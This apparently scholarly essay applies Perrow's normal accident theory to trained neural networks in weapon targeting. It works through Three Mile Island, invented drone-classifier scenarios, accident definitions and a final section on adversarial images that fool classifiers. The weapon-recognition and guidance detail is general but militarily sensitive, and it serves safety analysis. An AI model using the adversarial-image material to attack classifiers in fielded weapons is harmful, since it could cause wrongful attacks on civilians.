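# Trained neural networks in weapons as a source of interactive complexity

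## Perrow's theory of accidents and what changes when a weapon's software is trained

Normal accident theory, which comes from the sociology of organisations, explains why some technologies produce serious accidents however carefully people run them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and set it out at length in *Normal Accidents* (1984, enlarged in 1999). Its central term is interactive complexity, which a system has when its parts can affect one another in unfamiliar, unplanned or unexpected sequences that the people in charge cannot see, or cannot understand at the time.

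Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) lists weapon systems among the technologies the theory covers, along with nuclear plants, aircraft and hospitals. Engineers used to write the instructions that a missile or drone followed to recognise a target and steer towards it. Since 2001, neural networks trained on examples have increasingly taken over these tasks. Whether this adds interactive complexity depends on what the network does inside the weapon and on Perrow's definition of the term, which is narrower than the everyday sense of "complex".

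### Component failures and system accidents

Perrow divides any system into four levels. A part is the smallest piece worth naming, such as a valve. Parts that work together make a unit (a steam generator), related units make a subsystem (a cooling circuit), and the subsystems together make the system (the plant). Perrow calls damage that stops at a part or a unit an "incident". He uses "accident" only for damage that reaches a subsystem or the whole system and disrupts its output.

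Perrow distinguishes two kinds of accident. In a component failure accident, one or more failures lead to harm along a sequence the designers had anticipated. In a system accident, or normal accident, several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. The classification does not depend on the number of deaths. In his entry, Perrow does not count the Challenger space shuttle, Bhopal, Chernobyl or Exxon Valdez disasters as system accidents, because in each case designers, managers and workers made large and avoidable mistakes. Later writers have applied the term less strictly. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023), an essay applying the theory to AI, presents Chernobyl as a disaster that unfolded much as Perrow had outlined.

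Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, but he expects them to be rare: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." Component failure accidents are far more common, and he thinks people could prevent them.

### Interactions and coupling

Two properties determine how prone a system is to accidents of the second kind. One is how its parts interact. Linear interactions are either part of the expected production sequence or easy to see. A crane cable snapping above a boiler is unplanned, for example, but the operator knows at once what will happen. Complex interactions are unintended, or intended and then forgotten, and they stay hidden while they happen.

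Perrow's book illustrates them with a tanker, the Dauntless Colocotronis, which scraped a wreck in the Mississippi. The crew felt a slight jar. The gash happened to lie where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped in, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded.

Perrow adds two warnings that later applications of his theory often omit. The first is that complexity is a matter of degree, because linear interactions predominate in every system and complex ones are few even in a complex system. The second is that advanced technology or a large number of components does not make a system complex; he classes the production of F-16 fighters as linear and a university as complex.

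The other property is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly forces the next. Steps cannot be delayed or reordered, only one method achieves the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or people. Any buffers or backups must be designed in from the start. Loosely coupled systems allow delays and improvised repairs.

Perrow places systems on a chart, with interactions running from linear to complex on one axis and coupling from loose to tight on the other. An assembly line is linear and loose. A dam is linear and tight, so people can understand its failure but may be unable to stop it. A university is complex and loose, so a department can find a substitute for an absent teacher. Nuclear plants are complex and tight, so failures combine in ways operators cannot follow and spread before operators can work out what is happening. Systems can move on the chart.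 Perrow writes that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were technically feasible.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, the theory's founding case, illustrates these terms. Perrow, who wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the accident, described it in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre's study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, gives the timings.

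In the early hours of 28 March 1979, a seal leaked in the plant's cooling system. Moisture reached an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that the reactor needed for cooling. Emergency pumps started, but their water was blocked by two valves that workers had left closed after a routine test. A repair tag covered an indicator light that would have revealed the problem. The reactor shut down automatically, but its core kept giving off heat. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam, then stuck open. All of this happened within thirteen seconds.

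Water now escaped through the relief valve while a light on the control panel showed that the valve was closed. Scharre writes that the light had failed. According to Perrow's 1981 account, it worked as designed. The light had been added after an earlier failure of the same valve, and it showed whether a signal had been sent to the valve, not whether the valve had moved. Perrow's account seems more reliable, given his work for the commission. It is also more troubling, because repairing the light would not have helped.

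The core had no gauge for its water level, so operators relied on readings from the pressurizer, a vessel that regulates pressure in the circuit. The pressurizer's level and pressure were rising while pressure in the core fell, because water in the core was turning to steam. The operators feared that the pressurizer would fill completely, which can damage the plant. They followed their training and cut back the emergency injection of water that the core needed. It took them eight minutes to find the closed valves and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one. Over half the core melted. In his entry, Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before, and judges that the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone.

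An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which was considering a similar reactor, had foreseen much of this. The engineer described the misleading pressure and the operators' likely response in a memo that reached the reactor's builder eleven months earlier. In September 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also cut back injection after the same kind of valve stuck, but their plant was running at about nine per cent of capacity, and they found the fault before it harmed the core. Perrow replies that such warnings stand out only in hindsight, since utilities were sending the regulator some 2,000 event reports a year. That is a fair defence of the operators, but it leaves a weakness in the definition, because "unanticipated" has to mean unanticipated by somebody in particular, and Perrow does not always say by whom.

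His encyclopedia entry gives eight marks of a complex system, each with a linear opposite. Incidents from his writings illustrate them.

| Mark of a complex system | Linear opposite | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Spatial segregation | Oil from the tanker's tank reached the engine room by way of the pump room between them |
| Common-mode connections | Dedicated connections | One change in the environment strikes many components at once |
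| Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems | A chemical plant heats one stage with waste heat from another |
| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions | Staff at Three Mile Island cooled the core with two pumps built for other work, and one soon failed |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops | Less injected water meant more steam in the core, and the steam kept the misleading reading high |
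| Multiple and interacting controls | Single-purpose, segregated controls | Injected water cooled the core and also pushed up the pressurizer reading |
| Indirect information | Direct information | The valve light showed the command and not the valve |
| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding | The builder's own experts at the site found the event mysterious |

Military systems had these features long before they used trained networks. *Normal Accidents* recounts a false missile alert at NORAD, the North American air defence command. To confirm that its lines were open, NORAD continuously sent its command posts a test message in the same format as a real attack warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. A chip worth 46 cents failed and changed the zero to a two. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's staff knew what the equipment was supposed to send, but had no monitor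 showing what it actually sent. People had designed every step of that system and it still had hidden interactions, so a fair comparison cannot assume that weapons built the older way are free of them.

### A recognition task in written rules

Suppose a drone has to pick out armoured vehicles with an infrared camera. The figures that follow are invented, but the method is standard. Software groups warm pixels into blobs, and each blob must pass three tests that an engineer has written.

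- Size. The length of the object is the number of pixels it covers, times the angle each pixel spans, times the distance. A blob 18 pixels long, at 0.0002 radians per pixel and 2,000 metres, is 18 × 0.0002 × 2,000 = 7.2 metres long. The rule accepts anything from 5 to 9 metres.
- Heat. The object must be at least 4 degrees warmer than the ground around it.
- Shape. It must be between 1.5 and 3 times as long as it is wide.

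Hand-written targeting rules make mistakes, but someone reading the code can predict many of them. If the rules identify a tank by its size and engine heat, for example, they will mistake a large van with a warm engine for a tank and miss a tank that has stood cold all night.

Faults elsewhere in the weapon can also affect the recognition rule. If the laser rangefinder hits a hedge halfway to the vehicle and reports 1,000 metres, the computed length drops to 3.6 metres and the software rejects a real tank. The rangefinder and the recognition rule have interacted in a way that quite possibly nobody planned for. But an engineer can find the recorded length of 3.6 metres afterwards and trace the error to the range.

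### The same task with a trained network

The trained version replaces the hand-written tests with a neural network, a long calculation containing thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear step, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The next layer does the same to the results. The network takes in pixel values and produces a single number z, which the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts into a confidence score between 0 and 1.

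At the start the weights are random and the scores are worthless. Training means adjusting them with a large set of images that people have labelled "vehicle" or "not vehicle". For each image a formula called the loss measures how bad the score is. A common choice is −ln(p) when the image does show a vehicle and −ln(1 − p) when it does not. A vehicle that scores 0.9 costs 0.105; one that scores 0.1 costs 2.303, about twenty-two times as much. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the average loss, and the training program moves every weight a little that way:

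new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

The program repeats this many thousands of times. Engineers then test the network on labelled images they kept out of training, freeze the weights and usually load the same file into every weapon of that type.

In use, written code compares the score with a threshold, say 0.8. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed vehicles. The score can be read as a probability only if the network is well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the objects scoring 0.9 are vehicles. Training does not guarantee good calibration.

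When a weapon's software is trained, the engineer no longer has a list of reasons for its decisions. Each layer of the network works on combinations from the layer before, so the effect of one input depends on the others. A warm patch might raise the score against gravel and lower it against snow. This is feature interaction within one component, whereas Perrow's theory requires component interaction, in which the behaviour of one component changes what another does. The boundary between the two is partly a matter of choice. Peter Ladkin, writing on the classification of aviation accidents, points out that whether a failure counts as a component failure or an interaction failure depends on how the analyst has divided up the system. This is especially relevant to a neural network, because people disagree about what its components are.

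The other new dependence is on the training images. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, such as between summer images and a winter battlefield, or between one army's vehicles and another's. Bianchi and colleagues describe models as trained on a subset of the world and poor at generalising to new information. Their short opinion essay raises the concern but contains no measurements, so it doesn't establish how large the effect is for a given seeker. Written rules have the same problem, since a 4-degree margin that suits a cool night may fail on hot sand. But an engineer posted to a desert can find that margin in the code and question it, whereas no single weight in a network corresponds to an assumption about sand.

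### From sensor to steering

Recognition is one stage in a chain, and training can enter at several points.

| Stage | What it does | Where training typically enters |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Turns heat, light or radar echoes into a stream of images or signals | Little; mostly hardware and fixed formulas |
| Tracker | Links the same object from one image to the next and predicts where it will be | Sometimes; often a written formula |
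| Classifier | Returns a score for each tracked object | The usual place for a neural network |
| Engagement decision | Compares the score with the threshold and applies limits of area, time or human approval | Seldom; mostly written rules and people |
| Steering | Turns the target's position into commands for fins, motors or rotors | Either a written guidance law or a learned control policy |

Proportional navigation is a widely used written law for steering missiles, and an engineer can work through it on paper. The missile's sideways acceleration equals a constant, usually between 3 and 5, times the closing speed, times the rate at which the line from missile to target is turning.

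A learned control policy is a network that takes in the weapon's situation (position, speed, the target's bearing) and returns a command. Developers have no set of correct commands to train it on, so they use reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. The policy flies a simulated weapon many thousands of times. A formula written by the developers adds reward for closing on the target and subtracts it for wasting energy or crashing, and the training program adjusts the network's weights towards whatever raised the total. The developers choose the reward and the simulator but don't specify the manoeuvres, which emerge from training. Any difference between the simulator and real flight conditions is also a distribution shift.

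This chain has several of Perrow's marks of interactive complexity, however its stages are built. It contains a feedback loop, because steering moves the camera, which changes the next image and therefore the score, and a low score may lead the software to drop the track and turn elsewhere. The tracker and classifier have a common-mode connection, because they depend on the same camera. Common-mode connections also extend across a fleet. Scharre observes that thousands of people on a battlefield are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way, whereas copies of one weapon may share a single failure mode. He was writing about autonomous weapons in general, and the risk applies to identical copies of hand-written code as well as to identical weights.

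The rangefinder fault shows more clearly what training changes. Suppose the trained version crops a square around each tracked object, sized to cover 12 metres at the reported distance, and passes it to the network. At the true distance of 2,000 metres, the square is 30 pixels wide and the vehicle fills 60 per cent of its width. With the false reading of 1,000 metres, the square is 60 pixels wide and the vehicle fills 30 per cent. If the training images never showed vehicles so small in the frame, the score may or may not fall, and it may even depend on what else the wider square includes. The record afterwards contains a score of, say, 0.55, which does not indicate a rangefinder fault the way the length of 3.6 metres does.

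Bianchi and colleagues describe a similar loss in machine translation. Older systems worked in separate steps, each with sanity checks that could catch an error before it spread, while a single network now covers all the steps without those checks. This is the most useful part of their argument for weapons, and it relates to what Perrow calls indirect information and limited understanding. They also cite the language model GPT-3's 175 billion parameters as a sign of complexity, but this is weaker evidence because Perrow expressly refuses to measure complexity by the number of components.

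Coupling depends much more on the weapon around the network. Scharre compares two radar-hunting weapons that could use the same seeker and targeting algorithm. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has picked, while the Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. A misidentification by the Harpy could do more damage because it has more time and space to come across a wrong target. Scharre also distinguishes between weapons that wait for a person to approve each engagement, weapons that a person can only interrupt, and weapons that nobody can supervise. Waiting for approval is slack in Perrow's sense. Replacing written rules with a trained classifier doesn't change that slack unless commanders take better recognition as a reason to remove the approval step.

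Scharre's warning that such weapons will eventually have normal accidents is about how much freedom the machine has. It does not compare software that people wrote with software fitted to data. The main question in that comparison is whether replacing the written tests for size, heat and shape with a trained network adds interactions between the weapon's parts that nobody planned or can see.

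## Is a neural network's mistake a component failure or a system accident?

Suppose the drone with the trained classifier flies over a farm. The network gives a tractor a score of 0.93, which is above the threshold of 0.8, and the drone dives at it. Nothing else in the weapon has gone wrong. Writers who apply Perrow's theory to AI disagree about whether this is a component failure or a system accident. If it is a component failure, engineers can treat the network like any other unreliable part by measuring its error rate, trying to lower it and adding a check on the network's output. Those measures may not be enough if it is a system accident, and in that case the network has added interactive complexity to the weapon.

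### The argument for component failure

Perrow's definition favours calling the mistake a component failure. In *Accidents, Normal*, a system accident needs two or more failures that interact, and the tractor case has only one. A wrong label leading to a wrong attack is also the first thing anyone designing such a weapon would worry about.

Nobody anticipated this particular tractor, but designers seldom anticipate failures in that much detail. An engineer who plans for a stuck valve does not need to know whether grit, rust or a bent stem will cause it, only that the valve may be open when it should be shut, and what would follow. Similarly, nobody can list all of a classifier's possible inputs, but its output is a single number that the next stage either accepts or rejects. For any one object, the possible errors are accepting something that is not a vehicle and rejecting something that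 is. Designers can trace the effects of both errors through the rest of the weapon without knowing anything about the weights.

The valve comparison is less useful for estimating how often things go wrong. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) review past disasters for lessons that AI developers have not learned. (AUC is a common score for how well a classifier separates two classes.) They object that organisations often multiply the small failure probabilities of separate parts, get a tiny number and ignore the risk.

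Suppose the drone's network wrongly accepts 1 farm vehicle in 100, and the designers require five frames in a row above the threshold before an attack. If the five errors were independent, the chance of a wrong attack on a given tractor would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But five frames taken within a fraction of a second show almost the same picture, and a network with frozen weights gives them almost the same score, so the real chance could be close to 1 in 100. Written rules have the same weakness, since a van with a warm engine passes the heat test in every frame, but an engineer reading the rule can see more easily that checking more frames won't help.

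### The argument for a system accident

The opposite argument starts from opacity. Scharre calls neural networks a "black box" because they learn from large data sets, and even their designers may not understand the resulting internal structure. He cites a 2015 study by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune in which image classifiers identified animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence, in patterns that look to people like static or wavy lines. Scharre worries that these mistakes are so unlike human ones that an operator has no good way to predict when the next will occur. But the researchers generated the images to fool the classifiers, so the study shows how strange the errors can be, not how often a weapon would make them.

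Scharre writes that complex rule-based systems, like neural networks, can be opaque to trained users and even to their designers. One of his examples is a flight of eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all failed when they crossed the international date line. His source is a retired general's remarks on CNN, so the details are limited. The location of the date line was well known, but testing had still missed its effect on the aircraft's software.

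Some writers locate the accident inside the network. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) argue that the unobserved regions of a network's latent space are prone to normal accidents. Latent space is the range of internal number patterns that the network can produce between input and output. They associate normal accidents with components that are densely connected, tightly coupled and opaque.

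If the components are the network's units, the description fits every calculation the network performs, including the correct ones. In the tractor case no unit failed, because every multiplication and sum was correct. Perrow's theory is about how failures combine, and at this level there are none. Feldman and colleagues also point out, independently of Perrow's theory, that an enemy can download a public model and search for inputs it gets wrong. Developers who adapt that model for a weapon usually retrain only a small part of it, so the weaknesses would probably survive.

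The legal scholar Matthijs Maas makes the broadest claim, arguing in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018) that AI systems meet all the relevant criteria for normal accidents. His support is uneven. He cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, but that figure describes software that people wrote. A trained network may need few lines of code, and its mistakes are mostly not coding errors.

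A common-mode failure usually means that several parts fail together because they share a cause. Maas also says that AI systems suffer from common-mode failures, but the reason given is that it can be unclear whether an error came from a sensor, the training data or an attack. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), uses "common mode" in a similar way. Not knowing which part is at fault is a serious but separate problem of diagnosability.

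Maas's point about near misses is stronger. Organisations learn from close calls, but he points out that for some AI applications nobody knows what one would look like. If the tractor had scored 0.79, the drone would have flown on, and the log would have recorded an ordinary rejection.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, instead classify an accident as normal if the operators cannot comprehend the events and interactions that led to it. The tractor attack might qualify, since an operator who sees a score of 0.93 does not know what produced it. But Williams and Yampolskiy also accept Perrow's point that a process which looks complex to a novice can become linear with experience. The same attack could then be a normal accident for a new operator and a component failure for a veteran who has seen the network confuse tractors with armoured vehicles.

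### Feature interaction and component interaction

"Interaction" has an exact meaning in statistics, which helps to separate what happens inside the network from what happens between the weapon's parts. Take a function f of two features, each either present (1) or absent (0). The mixed difference is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

It measures how much the effect of one feature changes when the other is present. If the result is zero, the two effects add together. Any other result indicates a feature interaction.

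Let the two features be "hot" and "tracked", where tracked means that the vehicle runs on tracks like a tank. Suppose a network returns 0.9 when both are present, 0.1 when only one is, and 0 when neither is:

0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.7

Heat adds 0.1 to the score of an object without tracks and 0.8 to the score of an object with them. Now take the written rule "hot AND tracked", which returns 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise:

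1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1

As measured by the mixed difference, the features interact more strongly in the rule than in the network. But an engineer put that interaction there on purpose, and anybody can see it in the code. Perrow's definition concerns interactions that are unplanned and hidden, and the mixed difference doesn't measure whether an interaction is either of these.

The result also depends on which stage of the calculation one measures. The network computes a number z before it produces each score p. Suppose z starts at −6.59 and each feature adds 4.39 to it, regardless of the other feature.

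| Features present | z | Score p |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −6.59 | 0.001 |
| Hot only | −2.20 | 0.10 |
| Tracked only | −2.20 | 0.10 |
| Both | 2.19 | 0.90 |

The scores are the same as before, apart from rounding, but the mixed difference in z is 2.19 + 2.20 + 2.20 − 6.59 = 0. The features don't interact until the last step, and all of the 0.7 comes from the curve that turns z into a score. So a large feature interaction in the output does not prove that the network's internal computation is intricate.

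Training does increase the number of interactions that nobody chose. The written version has three tests, which form three pairs, and an engineer can check each pair. The network receives an image of 30 by 30 pixels, so its 900 inputs form 900 × 899 / 2 = 404,550 pairs, and the mixed difference for any pair can change with the values of the other 898 pixels. Even if every pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2^900 possible images, a 271-digit number. The written rules also start from pixels, but they reduce them to a length, a temperature difference and a ratio before comparing anything with a limit. Engineers lose visibility when a network replaces these rules, but only inside one component.

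The false range reading is a component interaction in both versions of the drone, but a designer can work out its effect in advance only in the version with written software. This seems to be the best argument that training adds interactive complexity, because feature interactions that nobody can list make the interactions between components harder to foresee. It doesn't show how often such combinations occur, or whether they are more dangerous than the ones in written software.

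### Whether one pass through a network is a sequence

A single pass through a frozen network is hardly the kind of sequence that Perrow's definition requires. In this respect the network is more like an enormous lookup table than like the events at Three Mile Island. Its layers compute in a fixed order, often within milliseconds, and nobody could intervene between the steps. The same image gives the same score every time, and in a simple image classifier nothing carries over from one pass to the next.

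Once the network is part of a moving weapon, its outputs can set off a sequence of events. Suppose that as the drone descends, its view of the tractor changes and the score falls from 0.93 to 0.55. The software drops the track, the camera widens its search, and a parked car scores 0.84. The network applies the same fixed mapping from image to score on every pass, but the shift from the tractor to the car also involves the tracker, the camera and the steering, in a sequence that quite possibly nobody planned for.

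Engineers met a comparable problem before neural networks were common. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "bursting", a fault of adaptive controllers, which adjust their own coefficients while they run. During long calm periods the signal carried too little information to determine the coefficients, so they drifted. Eventually the controller began to oscillate. The oscillation supplied a richer signal, the coefficients corrected themselves and the plant settled down. An operator unfamiliar with the effect would have had no explanation for either the upset or the recovery. Designers could not have predicted bursting by studying the controller alone, because it happened only when the controller was running a real plant.

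Bursting fits Perrow's idea of a hidden interaction quite well, but it occurred in software that was still adjusting itself. Frozen weights cannot drift this way, though the feedback loop around them can still behave unexpectedly.

A sequence of faults may also occur in the years before the weapon is used. In his entry, Perrow says that a system's design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment can all be faulty. The drone's mistake might result from a labelling guide that grouped tractors with military vehicles, a camera that the manufacturer changed after collecting the images, and a threshold that somebody chose using summer pictures. Kroll and colleagues write that treating a large model as one component combines a vast number of components, inputs and human choices into one, although it may seem to reduce interaction effects.

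On that reading, the tractor attack could be a system accident. But most faulty products, including a badly written rule, have several causes if an investigator looks far enough back. To make the reading useful, somebody would have to show that the earlier mistakes combined, for example by correcting one of them, retraining the network and checking whether it still accepts the tractor.

### When every component meets its specification

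Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks counting failures is the wrong way to explain accidents. The trade magazine Control quotes her as saying that "accidents are occurring even though nothing failed", because of problems in the system's design and in how its components interact. A component fails when it departs from its specification, so a system can do harm without any component failing.

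Trained classifiers fit this account well. Developers train a network partly because they cannot write down exactly what makes a patch of pixels an armoured vehicle. Instead, they specify a target, such as 95 per cent correct on a set of test images. A network that just meets this target gets 5 images in 100 wrong, and misclassifying the tractor may be the same kind of error. The network has not violated its specification, because the specification contains nothing about tractors.

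Written rules can also do harm while working as specified. A van that is 5.5 metres long, 2 metres wide and 10 degrees warmer than the road passes all three invented tests. But an engineer can compare those tests with what the designers wanted and see that nothing in them excludes vans.

Official definitions are broad enough to avoid the problem. UNIDIR adopts the US Department of Defense's 2012 wording, in which failure includes the "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". The drone performed as designed but not as intended, so it failed. UNIDIR reserves "accident" for failures that harm people in ways nobody intended. An attack on an empty tractor would therefore be a failure but not an accident. Perrow would instead look at how far the damage had spread through the system.

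*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI. One lesson is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Designers should look for hazards in the whole system, not only in the model. Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if the surroundings are bad enough. For the drone, a hazard might be having committed to attack an object that no independent source has confirmed. Designers could keep the drone out of this state without lowering the network's error rate, by requiring a second source or by limiting where the drone may attack.

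Dobbe illustrates the approach with a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing the highway. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the control system "was not designed to, and could not," identify the crossing lorry. It also found that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. On this account, the automation worked as designed, and the danger came from allowing people to rely on it where lorries cross the road.

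The three ways of classifying accidents can be compared on some invented cases.

| Case | Perrow: did several failures interact unexpectedly? | Williams and Yampolskiy: could operators follow it? | Leveson: did any component break its specification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules accept a warm van | No; one design fault, so a component failure | Probably, from the three measurements | No; the rules were inadequate |
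| The network accepts a tractor | No; one error, so a component failure | Perhaps not, so possibly a normal accident | No, if it met its accuracy target |
| A false range enlarges the square, the network accepts a barn, and an outdated map shows no buildings there | Yes, if nobody foresaw the combination | Probably not | The rangefinder and map did; the network perhaps did not |

The tractor attack gets a different answer in each column, although the facts are the same. A count of "normal accidents" among weapons with neural networks would mean little unless the people counting first agreed on a test.

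Researchers disagree in similar ways about real disasters. Perrow attributed Chernobyl to avoidable mistakes, but Kroll and colleagues use it as an example of harm from parts that worked as their designers had imagined.

Kroll and colleagues also dispute that such disasters were unforeseeable. They argue that in the cases they review, people knew about the hazards beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting. This objection matters for neural networks because engineers already know that classifiers can fail on pictures unlike their training images. If a developer leaves winter images out of the training set and the weapon then fails in snow, the accident looks more like Bhopal, which Perrow attributes to large mistakes, than like Three Mile Island. As engineers learn more about how networks fail, fewer accidents can count as unanticipated, even if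 the networks stay just as opaque.

### Coupling and the system around the network

Perrow's theory also requires tight coupling, and writers disagree about whether AI has it. Bianchi and colleagues place current AI among the complex but not tightly coupled systems on Perrow's chart, arguing that few systems connect several models. They expect future AI to be both complex and tightly coupled. They submitted their essay in September 2022, before products that chain models together became common. The essay is also not quite consistent, since they write in the introduction that AI systems already meet Perrow's criteria.

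Coupling in Perrow's sense concerns slack, so counting linked models measures it poorly. A single classifier connected directly to a warhead is tightly coupled. The remedy proposed for a language model that controls a car fits Perrow's meaning better. A screen would ask the user to confirm each operation, which puts a delay between an error and its effect.

Maas thinks many AI applications are already tightly coupled because they act so quickly, though he allows for exceptions. An algorithm that advises on prison sentences can be badly biased, but courts and prisons act slowly enough for somebody to notice the errors. In healthcare or transport, everyone involved has an interest in safety and may share what they learn. He argues that neither exception holds in battle, where speed brings an advantage and the other side is trying to make the system fail. UNIDIR likewise expects at least some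 autonomous weapons to be complex and tightly coupled, or to be parts of larger systems that are.

These authors are mostly describing different systems. Bianchi and colleagues work on language software, while Maas and UNIDIR have weapons and fast-moving markets in mind. It makes more sense to rate the coupling of a particular weapon than of "AI" in general, and Williams and Yampolskiy offer a procedure for doing so. An analyst lists the things the AI's output affects, called targets. In a chemical plant, these could be the electrical signal, the valve, the flow of liquid or the reaction downstream. For each target, the analyst rates coupling and complexity from 1 to 5, and notes how long the effect takes and whether operators could see and correct an error. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend repeating the exercise with different boundaries between the AI and its surroundings.

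The drone's network output takes a few milliseconds to reach the software that compares it with the threshold. The delay before an explosion could be seconds, or minutes if a person has to approve the attack. The procedure is useful because it makes an analyst state such differences, but the ratings remain matters of judgement. If two analysts rated the same drone 2 and 4 for complexity, they would have no measurement to settle the disagreement.

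Williams and Yampolskiy write that lethal autonomous weapons make normal accidents more dangerous because they can do so much more harm, not because they fail in new ways. Their claim is closer to Scharre's concern about how much damage a weapon can do before anybody stops it than to the claim that trained software creates hidden interactions.

### What would make the claim testable

Leveson, Dulac and two colleagues (2009) made the same complaint about Perrow's own classifications in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, which compares his chart with the historical record. Nuclear weapons are in the complex and tightly coupled corner, but in more than sixty years none had detonated by accident. Commercial aircraft are there too and have a very low accident rate. Mining is lower on the chart and has always been dangerous.

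A good record doesn't refute Perrow, because he expected system accidents to be rare. But his theory predicts very little, because it fits both a good record and a bad one.

Leveson and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two problems. Perrow compares the likelihood of accidents without specifying the kind of accident, so he puts a bakery and a refinery on the same scale although only the refinery can release large amounts of toxic or explosive material. He also gives each industry one position on the chart, although engineers can choose how tightly to couple a design. For example, he places space missions in the dangerous corner, but Leveson and colleagues say spacecraft designers use conservative, loosely coupled designs.

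Perrow admitted part of this in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote. He may have inferred how complex some systems were from roughly how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular. Leveson and colleagues recommend measuring interactions and coupling directly in actual designs. The statement "AI systems are complex" has the same weakness as Perrow's chart, because it gives one rating to everything from a spam filter to a missile.

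Testers could follow that recommendation and test the claim about weapons by comparing two versions of one drone, identical except that one uses the written tests and the other a trained network. They would define the hazard beforehand, say an attack on anything other than an armoured vehicle, and agree on a list of components. The designers of each version would write down every combination of faults they expected to matter. Then the testers would introduce faults in a simulator, singly and in pairs, and count the wrong attacks.

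The mixed difference works here too, with faults in place of features. Take invented results for a false range reading and an outdated map.

| Faults introduced | Wrong attacks per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| False range only | 5 |
| Outdated map only | 4 |
| Both | 60 |

If the effects added up, the two faults together would produce 5 + 4 − 2 = 7 wrong attacks. They produce 60, so the mixed difference, which measures the harm from component interaction, is 60 − 5 − 4 + 2 = 53. If the pair is missing from the designers' list, the interaction was unplanned. If operators watching the runs cannot identify the faults in the time available, it was also hidden. Ten possible faults make 45 pairs, so testing each version with no fault, each single fault and each pair takes 56 sets of runs, or 56,000 simulated flights per version at 1,000 runs per set.

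Such a test would also provide a record of harmless runs alongside the harmful ones, because a simulator records both. Accident investigations usually lack this comparison. Perrow notes in his entry that when investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame those conditions, but nobody checks the plants that had A and B and no accident.

Similar measurements exist for other software. Williams and Yampolskiy describe work by Besmira Nushi and colleagues on an image-captioning system with three parts: an object detector, a language model and a program that ranks the candidate captions. Nushi's team predicted types of error partly from how small errors in the separate parts built up into a failure. They did not compare the system with a version built from written rules, which is the comparison needed here.

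The test is limited because testers can introduce only the faults they think of, and a simulator's pictures may differ from real ones in ways that affect a network more than they affect written rules. Testers would also need to report the total number of wrong attacks separately, because the trained version could have more unplanned interactions and still make fewer mistakes overall. Even so, the claim would make a definite prediction that the trained version has more harmful combinations which its designers did not list and its operators could not diagnose. If both versions had about the same number, the claim would be wrong for that weapon, however opaque its network was.

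## Laboratory experiments on target recognition

Most recognition experiments test a trained network on its own, which is much narrower than testing a whole drone for faults. Researchers show the network images that differ in some respect from its training images and count the errors. This measures brittleness, a sharp loss of performance on inputs that differ, even slightly, from the training data. The experiments cover four causes of error: deliberate changes to the image, unfamiliar viewing conditions, reliance on the background, and training data that leave open how the network will behave outside the test set.

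### Small deliberate changes

By 2014 researchers had found that an invisible change to a photograph of a lion could make a network label it a library. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from meaningless patterns instead. They had a program search for images that AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, scored highly in each of 1,000 categories. The search produced the static and wavy lines that Scharre later cited.

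The search often failed. The pixel-by-pixel search produced a median confidence of only 21.59 per cent, and images in just 45 categories reached 99 per cent. A search limited to regular patterns did better, with a median of 88.11 per cent. The well-known figure of 99.6 per cent therefore describes only the successful examples. AlexNet was also weak by current standards, misclassifying 42.6 per cent of ordinary test photographs.

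Nguyen and colleagues added the deceptive images, with correct labels, to the training set of a small network that reads handwritten digits, but they could still find new images that fooled it after many rounds of retraining. The technologist Peter Eckersley reviewed the problem for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (2018). He wrote that defences made attacks harder but did not prevent them, and advised militaries not to use such classifiers where an enemy could influence the input.

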